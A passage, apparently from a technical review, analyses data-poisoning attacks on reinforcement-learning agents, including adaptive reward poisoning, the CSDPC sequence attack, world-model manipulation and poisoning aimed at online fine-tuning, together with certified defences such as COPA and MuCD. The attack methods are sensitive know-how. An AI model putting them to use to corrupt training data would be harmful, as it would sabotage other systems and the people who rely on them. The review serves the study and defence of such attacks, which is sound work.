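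The method treats each batch as a fixed dataset and does not predict later states or rewards. Its success is further evidence that an attack can work without using the structure of trajectories. It handles feedback by computing new poison as the policy changes. Foley and colleagues argue that this is necessary because policy-gradient learners discard data from obsolete policies, so poison in those data can no longer influence training. They did not test this by comparing old poison with new. Their argument also covers only direct influence, since old poison can still affect training through the current policy.

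When Foley and colleagues computed the poison for one Breakout agent and used it on another, the attack failed. Even when they poisoned every observation, the second agent never took the chosen action in the target state. Feedback could be one reason, because two agents that learn separately soon play differently and collect different data. But poison made for one classifier can also fail on another, and the experiment had no supervised comparison.

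### Steering the agent to the right states

An attacker who can see what the agent has learned can use rewards to steer where it goes next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, using a Q-learner that keeps a table of values. The attacker knows the environment, can change each reward by at most Δ, and wants the agent to follow a target policy in certain states. A non-adaptive attacker bases each change on the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attacker also uses the agent's current table.

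Some limits apply to both. Changes of at most Δ per step can shift any long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). When the workshop machine is worn, repairing it is worth 0.137 more than running it. If Δ is below (1 − γ) × 0.137/2 = 0.0068, the agent eventually learns to repair a worn machine whatever the attacker does. If Δ is above (1 + γ) × 0.137/2 = 0.13, the attacker can make it run the worn machine instead. The theorems don't settle whether an attack can succeed between these thresholds, but some attacks in this range succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The range exists because of delayed consequences. For the same difference in value, the two thresholds would be equal if only immediate rewards counted (γ = 0).

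Speed is where adaptive attacks have the advantage. The non-adaptive attacker must wait for the agent's random exploration to cover the environment, and this can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attacker uses false rewards to lure the agent to one target state at a time. Once the agent behaves as desired there, the attacker moves on to the next while preserving what the agent has learned. If Δ is large enough, the expected number of steps before the agent permanently adopts the target policy is at most

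k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + [|A|/(1 − ε)] × (|A|/ε)ᵏ × D

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, ε is the probability of a random action, and D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to travel between. In grid-like environments, this grows only polynomially with the number of states if there are few targets. However, each additional target multiplies the second term by |A|/ε, which is 20 for two actions and ε = 0.1.

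The exponential figure for non-adaptive attacks is an upper bound on the number of steps one particular attack needs, so it doesn't prove that all non-adaptive attacks are slow. But experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the difference. They used chains of 3 to 12 states and gave every attacker the same loose limit of Δ = 2. The number of steps grew exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack they could find, and linearly for the adaptive attacks. With a tight limit of Δ = 0.1 on a five-state chain, adaptive attacks were no faster than non-adaptive ones.

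The comparison on longer chains nearly isolates the effect of feedback, because the learner, the environment and the limit on each reward were the same. But seeing the table also lets the attacker calculate how large each false reward must be, which would help even if the learner couldn't choose its own data. Repeating the comparison with an agent that always acts at random would show how much seeing the table helps when the attacker can't steer the agent.

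Another result suggests that steering matters. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker with a standard deep RL algorithm, giving it full access to the table but no built-in strategy. It did not achieve all the target actions in any of four experiments. They think it did not find the rarely visited target states. When they started the same algorithm from the handmade luring strategy, it succeeded, and in one grid world it took about half as many steps as the handmade strategy alone.

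### Penalties for actions the agent learns to avoid

Xu and colleagues compared VA2C-P with a fixed rule that penalises an arbitrary action in each state. This rule exploits feedback even though the attacker cannot see what the agent has learned. The attacker in effect gives the agent a false task and relies on it to learn that task well. A second version of the rule penalises every action except an arbitrary one.

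As the attack succeeds, the attacker has to corrupt a smaller share of steps, because an agent that has learned to avoid the penalised actions rarely triggers the penalty. Suppose an agent has four actions and chooses at random 10% of the time. Once it learns to avoid one of them, it takes that action in only 2.5% of steps. In a fixed log of random play, the same action would appear in 25% of the records, and the attacker would have to falsify all of them to apply the same rule. Xu and colleagues prove that with a discrete set of actions, the expected share of corrupted steps is at most (1 − p)δ + p, where δ is the largest share of steps in which a successful learner takes suboptimal actions and p is the probability that the agent fails to learn the task.

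The damage this does depends on the task. In a maze with a single correct turn at some junction, an agent that avoids one direction in each place may never get out. In an open room it can take another route, so the attacker does better there by penalising all but one action.

The experiments covered eight simulated tasks and six deep RL algorithms, with limits on the share of corrupted steps ranging from 0.5% to 20%. Under the same limits, penalties or bonuses at random times usually did the least damage. Xu and colleagues' attacks mostly worked, but they failed in a few cases, such as against one type of deep Q-network learning to land a spacecraft. On MountainCar, where the agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill, the agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few epochs, as the theory predicts.

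This confirms that feedback can reduce how much data the attacker has to change, but the comparison with random timing doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, since randomly timed changes would also do little to a learner with fixed data. A cleaner test would apply the same penalties to online agents and to agents trained on fixed logs, and count the records the attacker had to change in each case.

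### When a cheap attack is possible at all

The same saving underlies a theorem by Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. They study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of each state and action. They call a task attackable if an attacker can make any competent learner follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

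The theorem reduces this question to an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false rewards, also linear in the features, that meet two conditions in every state the target policy visits. The reward for the target action must stay the same, so that the attacker has nothing to alter when the agent takes that action. The target action must also have a higher long-run value than every other action by some margin. The task is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin is positive.

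The features can make it impossible for false rewards to raise the target action's value above that of every other action. Suppose the target action's features are halfway between those of two other actions. Long-run values in a linear MDP, like rewards, are linear in the features, so the target action's value is always the average of the other two and cannot exceed both.

For single-step episodes, the theorem reduces to a known result for bandits, where actions have no effect on later states, so this kind of robustness doesn't come from trajectories. Longer episodes make the proof harder because a learner's earlier actions determine which states it visits. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues deal with this by imposing the conditions only on states that the target policy can reach.

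The experiments tested the theorem on three simulated control tasks, using learned linear representations because the tasks are not linear. When the theorem predicted that an attack would work, the agent adopted the target behaviour in 97–100% of cases. When it predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88–93% of cases. The prediction for the same task could change with the learned representation, so robustness here is a property of the representation and not necessarily of the original task.

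Finding a task robust also rules out only attacks whose total corruption grows more slowly than the length of training. If an attacker falsifies a fixed share of the records, however small, the total corruption grows in proportion to training. TrojDRL's attack falsifies a fixed 0.025% of states, so even a task found to be robust could be vulnerable to an attack of that size.

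## Experiments on fixed datasets

Offline training removes feedback but leaves serial dependence and delayed consequences. It also prevents the agent from correcting a planted error by interacting with the environment, as *CS-GBA* (2026), a backdoor attack on offline RL, points out.

### An attack on a whole batch of rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker all the knowledge and access that an attacker of a classifier usually has. The attacker sees the complete dataset, knows the learner's algorithm and can change any recorded reward. The learner first estimates the environment by averaging the recorded rewards for each state and action and counting how often each next state followed. It then computes the best policy for this estimate.

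The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy π† while changing the rewards as little as possible. Let R̂ be the average rewards in the poisoned log and P̂ the estimated transition probabilities. The attacker minimises the size of the change, subject to two conditions:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every state and action

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + m for every other action a

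Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards, and m is a safety margin. If γ were 0, Q would equal R̂, and the attacker would only have to give the target action the highest average reward in each state. This is close to poisoning a classifier whose classes are the actions. The supervised formulation therefore still applies if its conditions use long-run values instead of immediate rewards.

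Under the long-run conditions, an attacker who wants a learner to run the worn workshop machine rather than repair it has to raise the average recorded reward for running it from 0.1 to about 0.24, if the attacker changes no other reward. An attacker who compared only immediate rewards would change nothing, because running the machine already earns more immediately than repairing it.

Both conditions are linear, which makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the attack that changes the data least. The online version is NP-hard. Part of the difference is that Sun and colleagues' online attacker must also choose a few iterations to poison, while Ma and colleagues' offline attacker may alter every record. The offline attacker also doesn't have to predict what data a misled learner will collect next.

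Ma and colleagues prove that a successful attack always exists if every combination of state and action appears in the log. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, for instance, the attacker could record a reward of 0.1 for every target action and −0.9 for every other. They also prove that, if Δ is the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the margin on clean data, the attacker must change at least one reward by (1 − γ)Δ/2 or more, but never needs to change any reward by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2. Zhang and colleagues' two thresholds for an online Q-learner have the same form, so delayed consequences widen the range between the bounds with or without feedback.

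The smallest example has two states and a log of four records. Staying put earns a reward of 1, and moving to the other state earns 0. To make the learner always move, the attacker swaps these rewards, a change of size 2 (the square root of the sum of squared changes). An attacker who ignored later rewards would make the same swap, because both states have the same value and the later rewards cancel.

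They don't cancel in a grid world with two routes to a goal. The short route crosses two cells with a reward of −10 each, so the learner normally takes the long one. The smallest attack, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, altered just one reward in the entire log. It added 3.27 to the reward for trying to move up after reaching the goal, where the agent stays forever. Because the agent can collect this reward at every later step, it does better by arriving early, despite the two penalties. An attacker who looked only at the fork between the routes would have missed this option.

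Serial dependence does not affect these attacks. The learner uses averages and counts, which are the same in any order, so shuffling the log would change neither what it learns nor the best attack. Ma and colleagues also attacked a controller that learned from 400 consecutive steps of one simulated vehicle. These records were strongly correlated, but the controller fitted its model by least squares, which also does not depend on order. Changing 10 of the 400 rewards was enough to send the vehicle to a different destination.

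Attacks on neural networks also often select records individually. Like the attack by Qiu and colleagues, *CS-GBA* concentrates on transitions with large temporal-difference errors, wherever they occur in a trajectory.

### Erasing rare sequences

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attacker should look at sequences instead. Their starting point is a standard measure of how well a dataset covers a policy:

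C = the largest value of d(s,a)/μ(s,a)

Here d(s,a) is how often the policy being learned would be in state s and take action a, and μ(s,a) is how often that pair occurs in the data. If C is 2, the policy would visit some pair twice as often as it occurs in the data. A known bound on the shortfall in the policy's values is proportional to C.

Zhou and colleagues extend the ratio to sequences of l steps and show that it can reach C to the power l. For example, if the policy takes an action with probability ½ at each of five steps, and the data show it with probability ¼, the policy produces the whole sequence once in 32 attempts and the data contain it once in 1,024. The ratio is 2 at each step but 32 for the sequence. They conclude that poor coverage of sequences raises the bound on the error exponentially.

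This growth has little to do with serial dependence. The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancel, so how strongly one state depends on the last makes no difference. Five independent choices between slot machines would give the same 32. The bound can also be tightened. Applying the single-step bound to each of the five steps and adding the results gives a factor of 5 × 2 = 10, as long as the sequences start in states the policy usually visits. Even when the upper bound is large, the actual error may still be small.

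The theory also does not fully match the attack. Zhou and colleagues define the ratio only for sequences that occur in the data, which keeps it finite. An attacker who erased a rare sequence would therefore remove it from the calculation, and could lower the coefficient that the attack is supposed to raise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independence across steps and does not cover correlated changes, which they think could do more harm than the bounds suggest.

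The attack, CSDPC, works as follows:

1. Sort all recorded state-action pairs into a small number of clusters of similar behaviour, eight in the main test.
2. Describe every stretch of five steps by its clusters, dropping immediate repeats. Four steps of driving straight and one of turning become "straight, turn".
3. Count these patterns and select the rarest, up to the poisoning rate.
4. Try several small changes to the states and actions in each selected stretch, and keep the one that turns its pattern into the most common alternative.

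Each change to a state or action is limited to 5% of its largest number, and the rewards stay the same. Dropping the repeats matters a great deal. One learner's return after the attack was 438 with that step and 971 without it.

The table gives average returns before and after the attack, which poisons 1% of the dataset. Three tasks use simulated robots and have a million recorded steps each, while Carla, a driving simulator, has 100,000. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a common offline method that deliberately lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data.

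| Learner | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,132 → 438 | 3,158 → 380 | 4,822 → 626 | 191 → 61 |
| Behaviour cloning | 744 → 107 | 3,450 → 384 | 4,017 → 516 | 384 → 128 |

The average loss across four learners and four tasks was 83%. It rose to 90% when the attacker formed the clusters from the internal features of an agent trained on the clean data.

These are very large effects for such small changes, and Zhou and colleagues used only one random seed per environment. One Walker2D test in particular needs repeating, because an attacker with access to only 1% of the data still cut CQL's return by 70%. The poisoning rate in that test must be a share of the accessible data, because they also tried a rate of 5% with the same 1% access. If so, the attacker altered about 100 steps out of a million.

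It is also unclear whether lost coverage explains the damage. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the rare sequences did less harm than disguising them as common ones, although both remove the rare sequences equally thoroughly. They suggest that the disguised sequences also distort the common patterns. If so, some of the harm comes from false records rather than from the absence of rare sequences.

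### Consecutive and scattered edits

Zhou and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether an attacker benefits from editing neighbouring records. They selected critical ten-step stretches of the Walker2D data and changed either five consecutive steps or five scattered ones in each. The table shows CQL's return, which was 3,132 on clean data.

| Poisoning rate and basis of the clusters | Consecutive steps | Scattered steps |
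|---|---|---|
| 1%, raw data | 478 | 539 |
| 1%, agent's features | 377 | 419 |
| 5%, raw data | 372 | 443 |
| 5%, agent's features | 243 | 348 |

Consecutive edits did more damage than scattered ones in all four comparisons, as one would expect if serial dependence gives the attacker a reason to concentrate the edits. But in the first comparison the gap was only 61 points, or 2% of the clean return, and scattered edits alone reduced that return by 83%. All four comparisons also come from one learner on one task, without repeated seeds. Using ten clusters instead of eight changed the result of the main attack by 188 points, three times the 61-point gap.

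The scattered edits were also fairly close together, since they fell within the same ten steps, where the robot's successive states are much alike. Spreading the same number of edits over the whole dataset would separate the two cases better, as long as the attacker changed equally important records in both.

A second test compared two versions of CQL. The ordinary version uses one recorded reward before it relies on a value estimate, while the version with five-step returns adds up five. The five-step version did slightly better on clean data, with a return of 3,296, but under the same attack it fell to 297, compared with 438 for the one-step version. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm that learners that use more sequence information are more vulnerable.

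The mechanism is doubtful, though. A standard five-step target uses five rewards but not the intermediate states and actions. CSDPC alters states and actions but not rewards, so most of what the longer target adds is clean. The five-step learner may be more vulnerable for some other reason, but with one seed, a difference of 141 points could be chance. An attack on rewards would be a better test, because one false reward would directly enter five targets.

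### Cloned policies as a control

The behaviour-cloning results in Zhou and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about delayed consequences than the five-step test is. A cloned policy estimates no values, so false values cannot spread backwards through its training. Yet on each of the four tasks it lost almost the same share of its return as CQL did (86% for both on Walker2D, and 67% for cloning against 68% for CQL on Carla). The damage CSDPC does evidently doesn't depend on value learning.

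The damage could still depend on sequence when the policy runs, because early errors can lead to further ones, as they did for the cloned racing driver. But this happens after training, and would also happen to a policy trained on independently drawn examples.

The attack on that driver by Kalra and colleagues is a clearer example of ordinary poisoning, because it ignored the order of the frames. They also varied the share of accelerating frames that carried the red patch. Normal driving stayed about as good as before until this share passed 70–80%, and it collapsed at 100%. They attribute the collapse to unstable training, but a simpler explanation is that at 100% the dataset contains no examples of accelerating without the patch, so the driver doesn't learn to accelerate on a clean screen. A classifier trained on such a dataset would make the same mistake.

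### Edits that keep a trajectory consistent

The order of the data could help the defender more than the attacker, because changing only one copy of a state shared by two consecutive transitions leaves a contradiction in the log. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* measures how much avoiding this contradiction hampers the attacker.

The victim in that work plans with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. After learning from a million clean transitions, the network trains on 5,000 new ones, some of which the attacker has altered. The attack, SWAAP, first searches for a false world model whose predictions stay close to the truth but would lead the planner to act badly. It then changes recorded next states so that training pulls the victim's model towards the false one. This second step uses gradient alignment, as Foley and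 colleagues' attack did.

The basic version changes the copy of a state that ends one transition but not the copy that begins the next. A defender with the full trajectories could find every such edit by checking whether the two copies match, but the defences in the study did not include this check. The consistent version changes both copies and tries to choose a false state that could plausibly lead to the next recorded state.

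The table shows the returns on a task where a simulated humanoid must walk. The stealth weight sets how strongly the attacker favours inconspicuous changes over harmful ones.

| Edits | Transitions selected | Stealth weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 868 ± 15 |
| Both copies | 5% | Not stated | 784 ± 19 |
| One copy | 5% | 0.9 | 739 ± 172 |
| One copy | 10% | 0.9 | 521 ± 332 |
| One copy | 10% | 0.99 | 775 ± 50 |

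At the same 5% rate, consistent edits lowered the agent's return by 84 points and independent edits lowered it by 129. The direction makes sense, because the attacker has less freedom when a state has to fit both its neighbours. But the 45-point difference is small compared with the spread of 172, which measures variation between test episodes (the spreads of 15 and 50 are between training seeds). The stealth weight matters far more than consistency. At the 10% rate, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 brought the return back up from 521 to 775.

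The comparison also depends on how the poisoning rate is counted. The consistent version counts one altered state as one poisoned transition, although the change appears in two records, so a rate of 5% means altering up to 10% of the records. At the higher stealth weight, the return is 784 for the consistent version at 5% and 775 for independent edits to 10% of the records, so by this comparison consistency barely weakens the attack.

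Making the edits consistent may have made them slightly easier to detect by comparing each record with a trusted model. The average gap between the recorded next states and a clean model's predictions was 0.102 with consistent edits, but 0.090 both in clean data and with independent edits at the higher stealth weight. The shared states constrain the attacker, but on this evidence only weakly, and only if the defender keeps the trajectories in order.

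### Poison that appears in later online training

Many developers train an agent offline and then let it continue learning online. *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, by Yu, Kang and Zhang, presents an attack on this setup. The poisoned agent performs normally at the end of offline training, so testing it then doesn't reveal the attack. Its performance drops only when it starts to collect its own data, even though those data are clean.

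They explain the idea with a choice among eleven actions, of which the log covers only the middle three well. A conservative learner underestimates the other eight, so it keeps to the three it knows. If the attacker raised all eleven estimates by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and at first neither would the agent's behaviour. Once online, the agent would try the familiar actions, see their true rewards and lower its estimates for them. The unfamiliar actions would keep their inflated estimates and now look best, so the agent would turn to them and do badly until it had corrected those estimates too.

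An attacker cannot edit estimates directly, so Yu and colleagues looked for false rewards with a similar effect. Their attacker picks 2% of the transitions at random and trains a substitute learner on the dataset. The attacker then adjusts the rewards of those transitions to raise the substitute's estimates for randomly chosen actions, while keeping its behaviour on familiar ones intact. The average change to a poisoned reward was at most 4 and the largest at most 5. These changes are big for the Hopper task, where real rewards range from 0 to 6.

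Averaged over five seeds, poisoned and clean agents did about equally well throughout offline training. During online training, the poisoned Hopper agent's return fell from 3,000 to 2,600. An attacker with access to the victim's own network could lower it to 2,000. On Walker2D the return fell from 3,800 to 2,500, while clean agents fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000. Adding the same amount to every selected reward had almost no effect on either task, so higher rewards alone do not explain the drop.

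Feedback first triggers the damage here, when the agent's own corrections make the unfamiliar actions look attractive, and then repairs it as the agent gains more experience with those actions. The example with eleven actions needs only a learner that uses its estimates to choose what to try next. It would work without correlated records or delayed rewards.

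## Guarantees computed for trained agents

A certificate is a computed guarantee that no poisoning up to a given size could change a trained agent's action in a given state, or push its expected reward below a given bound. Proofs about robust estimators show how error grows with the share of false records, but their constants are too loose to show how much poisoning a particular agent could withstand. The main certificates for deep RL agents apply to offline training, and they depend heavily on whether poisoning is counted in transitions or trajectories.

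### Votes that a few examples cannot swing

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) built a certificate for image classifiers. They use a hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, to assign each training example to one of k partitions, and train a separate classifier on each partition. The classifiers then vote on every new image. Adding or removing one example alters one partition and therefore at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so a lead of 20 votes survives any nine additions or removals. A changed example counts as a removal plus an addition, because the new version may hash to a different partition.

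This argument relies only on vote counts, so the voting certificate holds for any dataset, even one whose examples are serially dependent. The guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues, by contrast, requires i.i.d. data. The voting certificate becomes useless, however, if one act of poisoning reaches many partitions.

### COPA and whole trajectories

Suppose a defender hashes each transition separately into 50 partitions, and an attacker contributes one false trajectory of 1,000 steps. Each partition receives about 20 false transitions. The chance that a given partition receives none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so this one trajectory could change all 50 votes.

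Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, therefore hash each trajectory as a whole, train one policy per partition and let the policies vote on every action. The false trajectory now reaches one partition and can change one vote. If n_a policies vote for the winning action and n_b for the runner-up, the action is safe against

K = (n_a − n_b)/2, rounded down

additions or removals of trajectories, apart from a small correction for ties. With 50 policies, K cannot exceed 25 however large the dataset is, and a replaced trajectory uses up two of the 25. The defender can compute K from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most K changes, the clean data would have led to the same action.

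Hashing whole trajectories does not weaken the guarantee against scattered edits. An attacker who alters ten transitions alters at most ten trajectories, and so reaches at most 20 partitions under either method. But scattering edits becomes the attacker's best option, because one false step in each of 25 trajectories can affect the vote as much as 25 false trajectories. Checks on the order of records push the attacker towards contiguous edits, so using both defences would leave the attacker fewer good options.

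Serial dependence makes the individual policies worse. Suppose a log contains 50 runs of the workshop machine, each 1,000 hours long. For estimating the share of sound hours, 1,000 hours picked at random from all the runs are equivalent to more than 700 independent observations, but one whole run is equivalent to only about 53. A policy that learns from a few whole runs therefore has less information than one that learns from as many transitions scattered across many runs.

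Wu and colleagues also use serial dependence to the defender's advantage. Neighbouring states often call for the same action, so their method also counts the policies' votes from the last few states. In their example, six policies split three against three in the current state, and a single corrupted policy could decide the outcome. Over the last seven states the vote is 36 to 6, which two corrupted policies cannot overturn. The method suits Freeway, a video game in which the player crosses a road and mostly moves forward. With 50 partitions, a window of four states raised the clean reward there from 10.95 to 11.65. In Breakout, where the paddle often has to change direction, the window cut the clean reward from 60 to 15.

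### Bounding the reward by searching a tree

Thresholds for the states that an agent normally visits do not bound its reward, because poisoning that changes one action may lead the agent into states for which nobody has computed a threshold. To account for this, Wu and colleagues search a tree of possible episodes. From the starting state, they list every action that the vote could produce after K changes to the dataset, follow each action to the next state, and repeat. The lowest total reward on any path is a lower bound on the poisoned agent's total reward.

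The search requires each action to lead to one known state. Running a sound workshop machine can leave it sound or worn, so the tree would also have to branch on chance, and its worst path would assume the worst chance outcomes as well as the worst actions. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the likely next states instead, to get a bound that holds with high probability. Even in a deterministic game, the number of paths can grow exponentially, so they searched only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout.

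The bound can also be too pessimistic because the search allows K changes at each state separately. One path may therefore require the attacker to corrupt some partitions for an early action and different ones for a later action, which no single attack of size K could do.

COPA's certificates protect against poisoning of only a small share of the data. The largest action threshold was about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset. Levine and Feizi's certificates for difficult images are similarly small. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, they certified at least half of the test images against nine additions or removals, also about 0.02%. The comparison is rough because one figure is a maximum and the other a median, but it does not suggest that trajectories are harder to certify than images.

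### Corruption during and after collection

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two attackers. One interferes while the data are being collected. If this attacker falsifies a sensor reading at noon, the operator may repair a working machine, and every later record in that run may change as a result. Liu and colleagues measure this attack by the number of trajectories it affects. The other attacker edits the stored dataset. Falsifying a record there doesn't change later ones, so they count the transitions altered.

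Their defence, MuCD, relies on differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if changing one unit of data hardly changes the probability of any result. Researchers devised this property to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it limits an attacker's records in the same way. Formally, for any two datasets D and D̃ that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible models,

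P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D̃) ∈ S) + δ

where M(D) is the model that the method learns from D, and ε and δ are small numbers. The probabilities come from randomness in training. The definition compares fixed datasets, so it doesn't require independent records either.

The protection weakens as the attacker changes more units. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) measure an attacker's failure by a non-negative quantity, such as the distance between the learned model and the one the attacker wants. When δ is zero, changing k units cannot reduce the expected value of this quantity below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. With ε = 0.1, at least about 37% of the clean value remains after ten units are changed, but as little as 0.7% may remain after 50.

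In RL, the designer has to decide what counts as one unit of data. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the trajectory. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the expert who supplied the data, which would also be the natural unit for defending against a dishonest contributor of many trajectories.

MuCD has a training method for each of its two units, transitions and trajectories. The transition method limits the size of the gradients at each training step and adds random noise. The trajectory method calculates how far training on each sampled trajectory would move the network, shortens any movement above a fixed limit, averages the movements and adds noise. A trajectory with 2,000 false steps can therefore move the network no further than one with a single false step. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies in this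 way, each with different noise.

### The two certificates

Let π be the agent that learns from the clean data, π̃ the agent that learns from data with up to r changes, and J the expected total reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, then

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(π) − bδ)

where ε and δ are now the values for r changes. For example, if J(π) = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the poisoned agent still earns at least 65.4 on average. Liu and colleagues obtain stronger results from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the effect of many training steps more tightly. Their bound for it simplifies to

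J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε) J(π) [J(π)/b]^(1/(α−1))

where α is a number above 1 that the defender chooses to get the best bound, and ε depends on α. Since J is an average over everything that can happen, these bounds need no tree search and apply to environments with randomness.

The defender still has to estimate J(π). Liu and colleagues use 500 plays, ten by each of the 50 policies, with a margin for sampling error that assumes the plays are independent. But ten plays by the same policy all depend on what that policy happened to learn. At their confidence level, the margin for 500 independent plays is about 9% of b. It would have to be about 28% if the policies differed so much that the 500 plays were only as informative as 50 independent ones. The defender's evaluation of the agents therefore relies on the i.i.d. assumption, even though the privacy guarantee doesn't.

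For single actions, let I_a be the probability that a policy trained in this way rates action a highest in a given state. In the version with ε and δ, poisoning cannot change the agent's choice of a if

e^(−ε) (I_a − δ) > e^ε I_a′ + δ for every other action a′

If action a has 90% support, the only alternative has 10% and δ is negligible, a is safe for any ε below 1.10. If the split is 60% to 40%, ε must be below 0.20. Liu and colleagues estimate support from the votes of the 50 policies, which limits what they can certify. Even if all 50 choose the same one of Freeway's three actions, their method can only establish support of at least about 85%.

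### What the defence certifies and what it costs

The table gives results for a deep Q-network. The certified attack sizes, measured in transitions and in trajectories, are averaged over the states the agent visits. Each game's dataset has two million transitions, which form 976 trajectories in Freeway and 3,648 in Breakout.

| Game | Defence | Clean reward | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
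| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
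| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

On Freeway at noise 1, the trajectory figure is smaller than the transition figure because it counts whole trajectories, and 32.6 trajectories contain about 67,000 transitions. The trajectory certificate thus covers roughly 500 times as many false records, if they lie in few trajectories. An attack that put one false record into each of 128 trajectories would be within the average transition certificate but nearly four times the average trajectory certificate.

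Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reward certificates. They suggest that an attacker who edits transitions can pick the most important ones, whereas not every change in a corrupted trajectory is hostile. That explanation conflicts with their definition, which lets the attacker replace every step of a trajectory however it likes. A more likely reason is that the trajectory method limits the influence of a whole trajectory, however many of its steps are false.

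On Breakout, the two figures are almost equal. A certificate for three trajectories also covers any three transitions, because three transitions can come from at most three trajectories. The trajectory method therefore protects the Breakout agent almost as well as the transition method does against changes to individual transitions, and much better against the corruption of entire trajectories.

Noise 1 lowers the clean reward by 16% on Freeway and 5% on Breakout. Stronger guarantees can reduce it much more. At noise 2, the Breakout agent loses 30%, and C51, another Q-learning method, loses 74%. Even the largest guarantees for transitions cover very few alterations compared with an attack such as CSDPC, which altered 10,000 of a million recorded steps.

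A low certified size doesn't necessarily mean an agent is fragile. With the simpler ε and δ accounting, the average certified size on Freeway at noise 1 falls to 0.3 for both units, although the training noise is the same. Liu and colleagues also attacked an agent with noise 2 on HalfCheetah by reversing all the rewards in some trajectories. With 10% of trajectories corrupted, the average return was 68 and the certified minimum was 49. With 20%, they were 61 and 23. The gap between the average return and the certified minimum may be due partly to a loose bound and partly to the attack, which didn't search for the most harmful changes.

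### Checking the comparison with COPA

Liu and colleagues report that their defence keeps at least half of the reward on Freeway with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, about 900 times the 0.008% they report for COPA. But the two percentages cannot refer to the same dataset, because 0.008% of the 976 trajectories in their Freeway dataset is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The COPA figure fits the dataset of 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used, where it corresponds to about ten trajectories.

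| Game | MuCD | COPA | Ratio of shares | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.17% of 976, about 70 | 0.008% of 121,892, about 10 | 900 | 7 |
| Breakout | 2.05% of 3,648, about 75 | 0.0075% of 209,049, about 16 | 270 | 5 |

Comparing the number of changed trajectories is fairer than comparing their share of the dataset, because the number of partitions limits how many changes COPA can certify. If a defender doubles the dataset but keeps 50 partitions, COPA's action certificate can still cover at most 25 trajectories, which is half the previous share. Even so, the counts are not strictly comparable, because COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes and MuCD counts it as one. COPA's bound also covers only the first 400 steps of a deterministic Freeway game, whereas MuCD's covers the expected reward of a whole episode.

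The action certificates are easier to compare because Liu and colleagues ran both defences in the same setting and picked noise levels with similar clean rewards. On Freeway, MuCD's average certified size was 58.7 trajectories at noise 2, nearly six times COPA's. On Breakout, its average was 7.6 at noise 1.5, only slightly above COPA's 6.6. MuCD's largest certified size on Breakout was 99, compared with 25 for COPA, but COPA cannot certify more than 25 with 50 partitions.

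### Weighting trajectories without a certificate

Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, also judge each trajectory as a whole. They assume the defender has a small set of trajectories known to be clean, and train a network, the discriminator, to tell these from the trajectories in the main dataset. If the discriminator gives a trajectory a probability d of belonging to the clean set, every step in that trajectory gets a weight of d/(1 − d), kept between 0.001 and 2, when the policy learns to copy the recorded actions.

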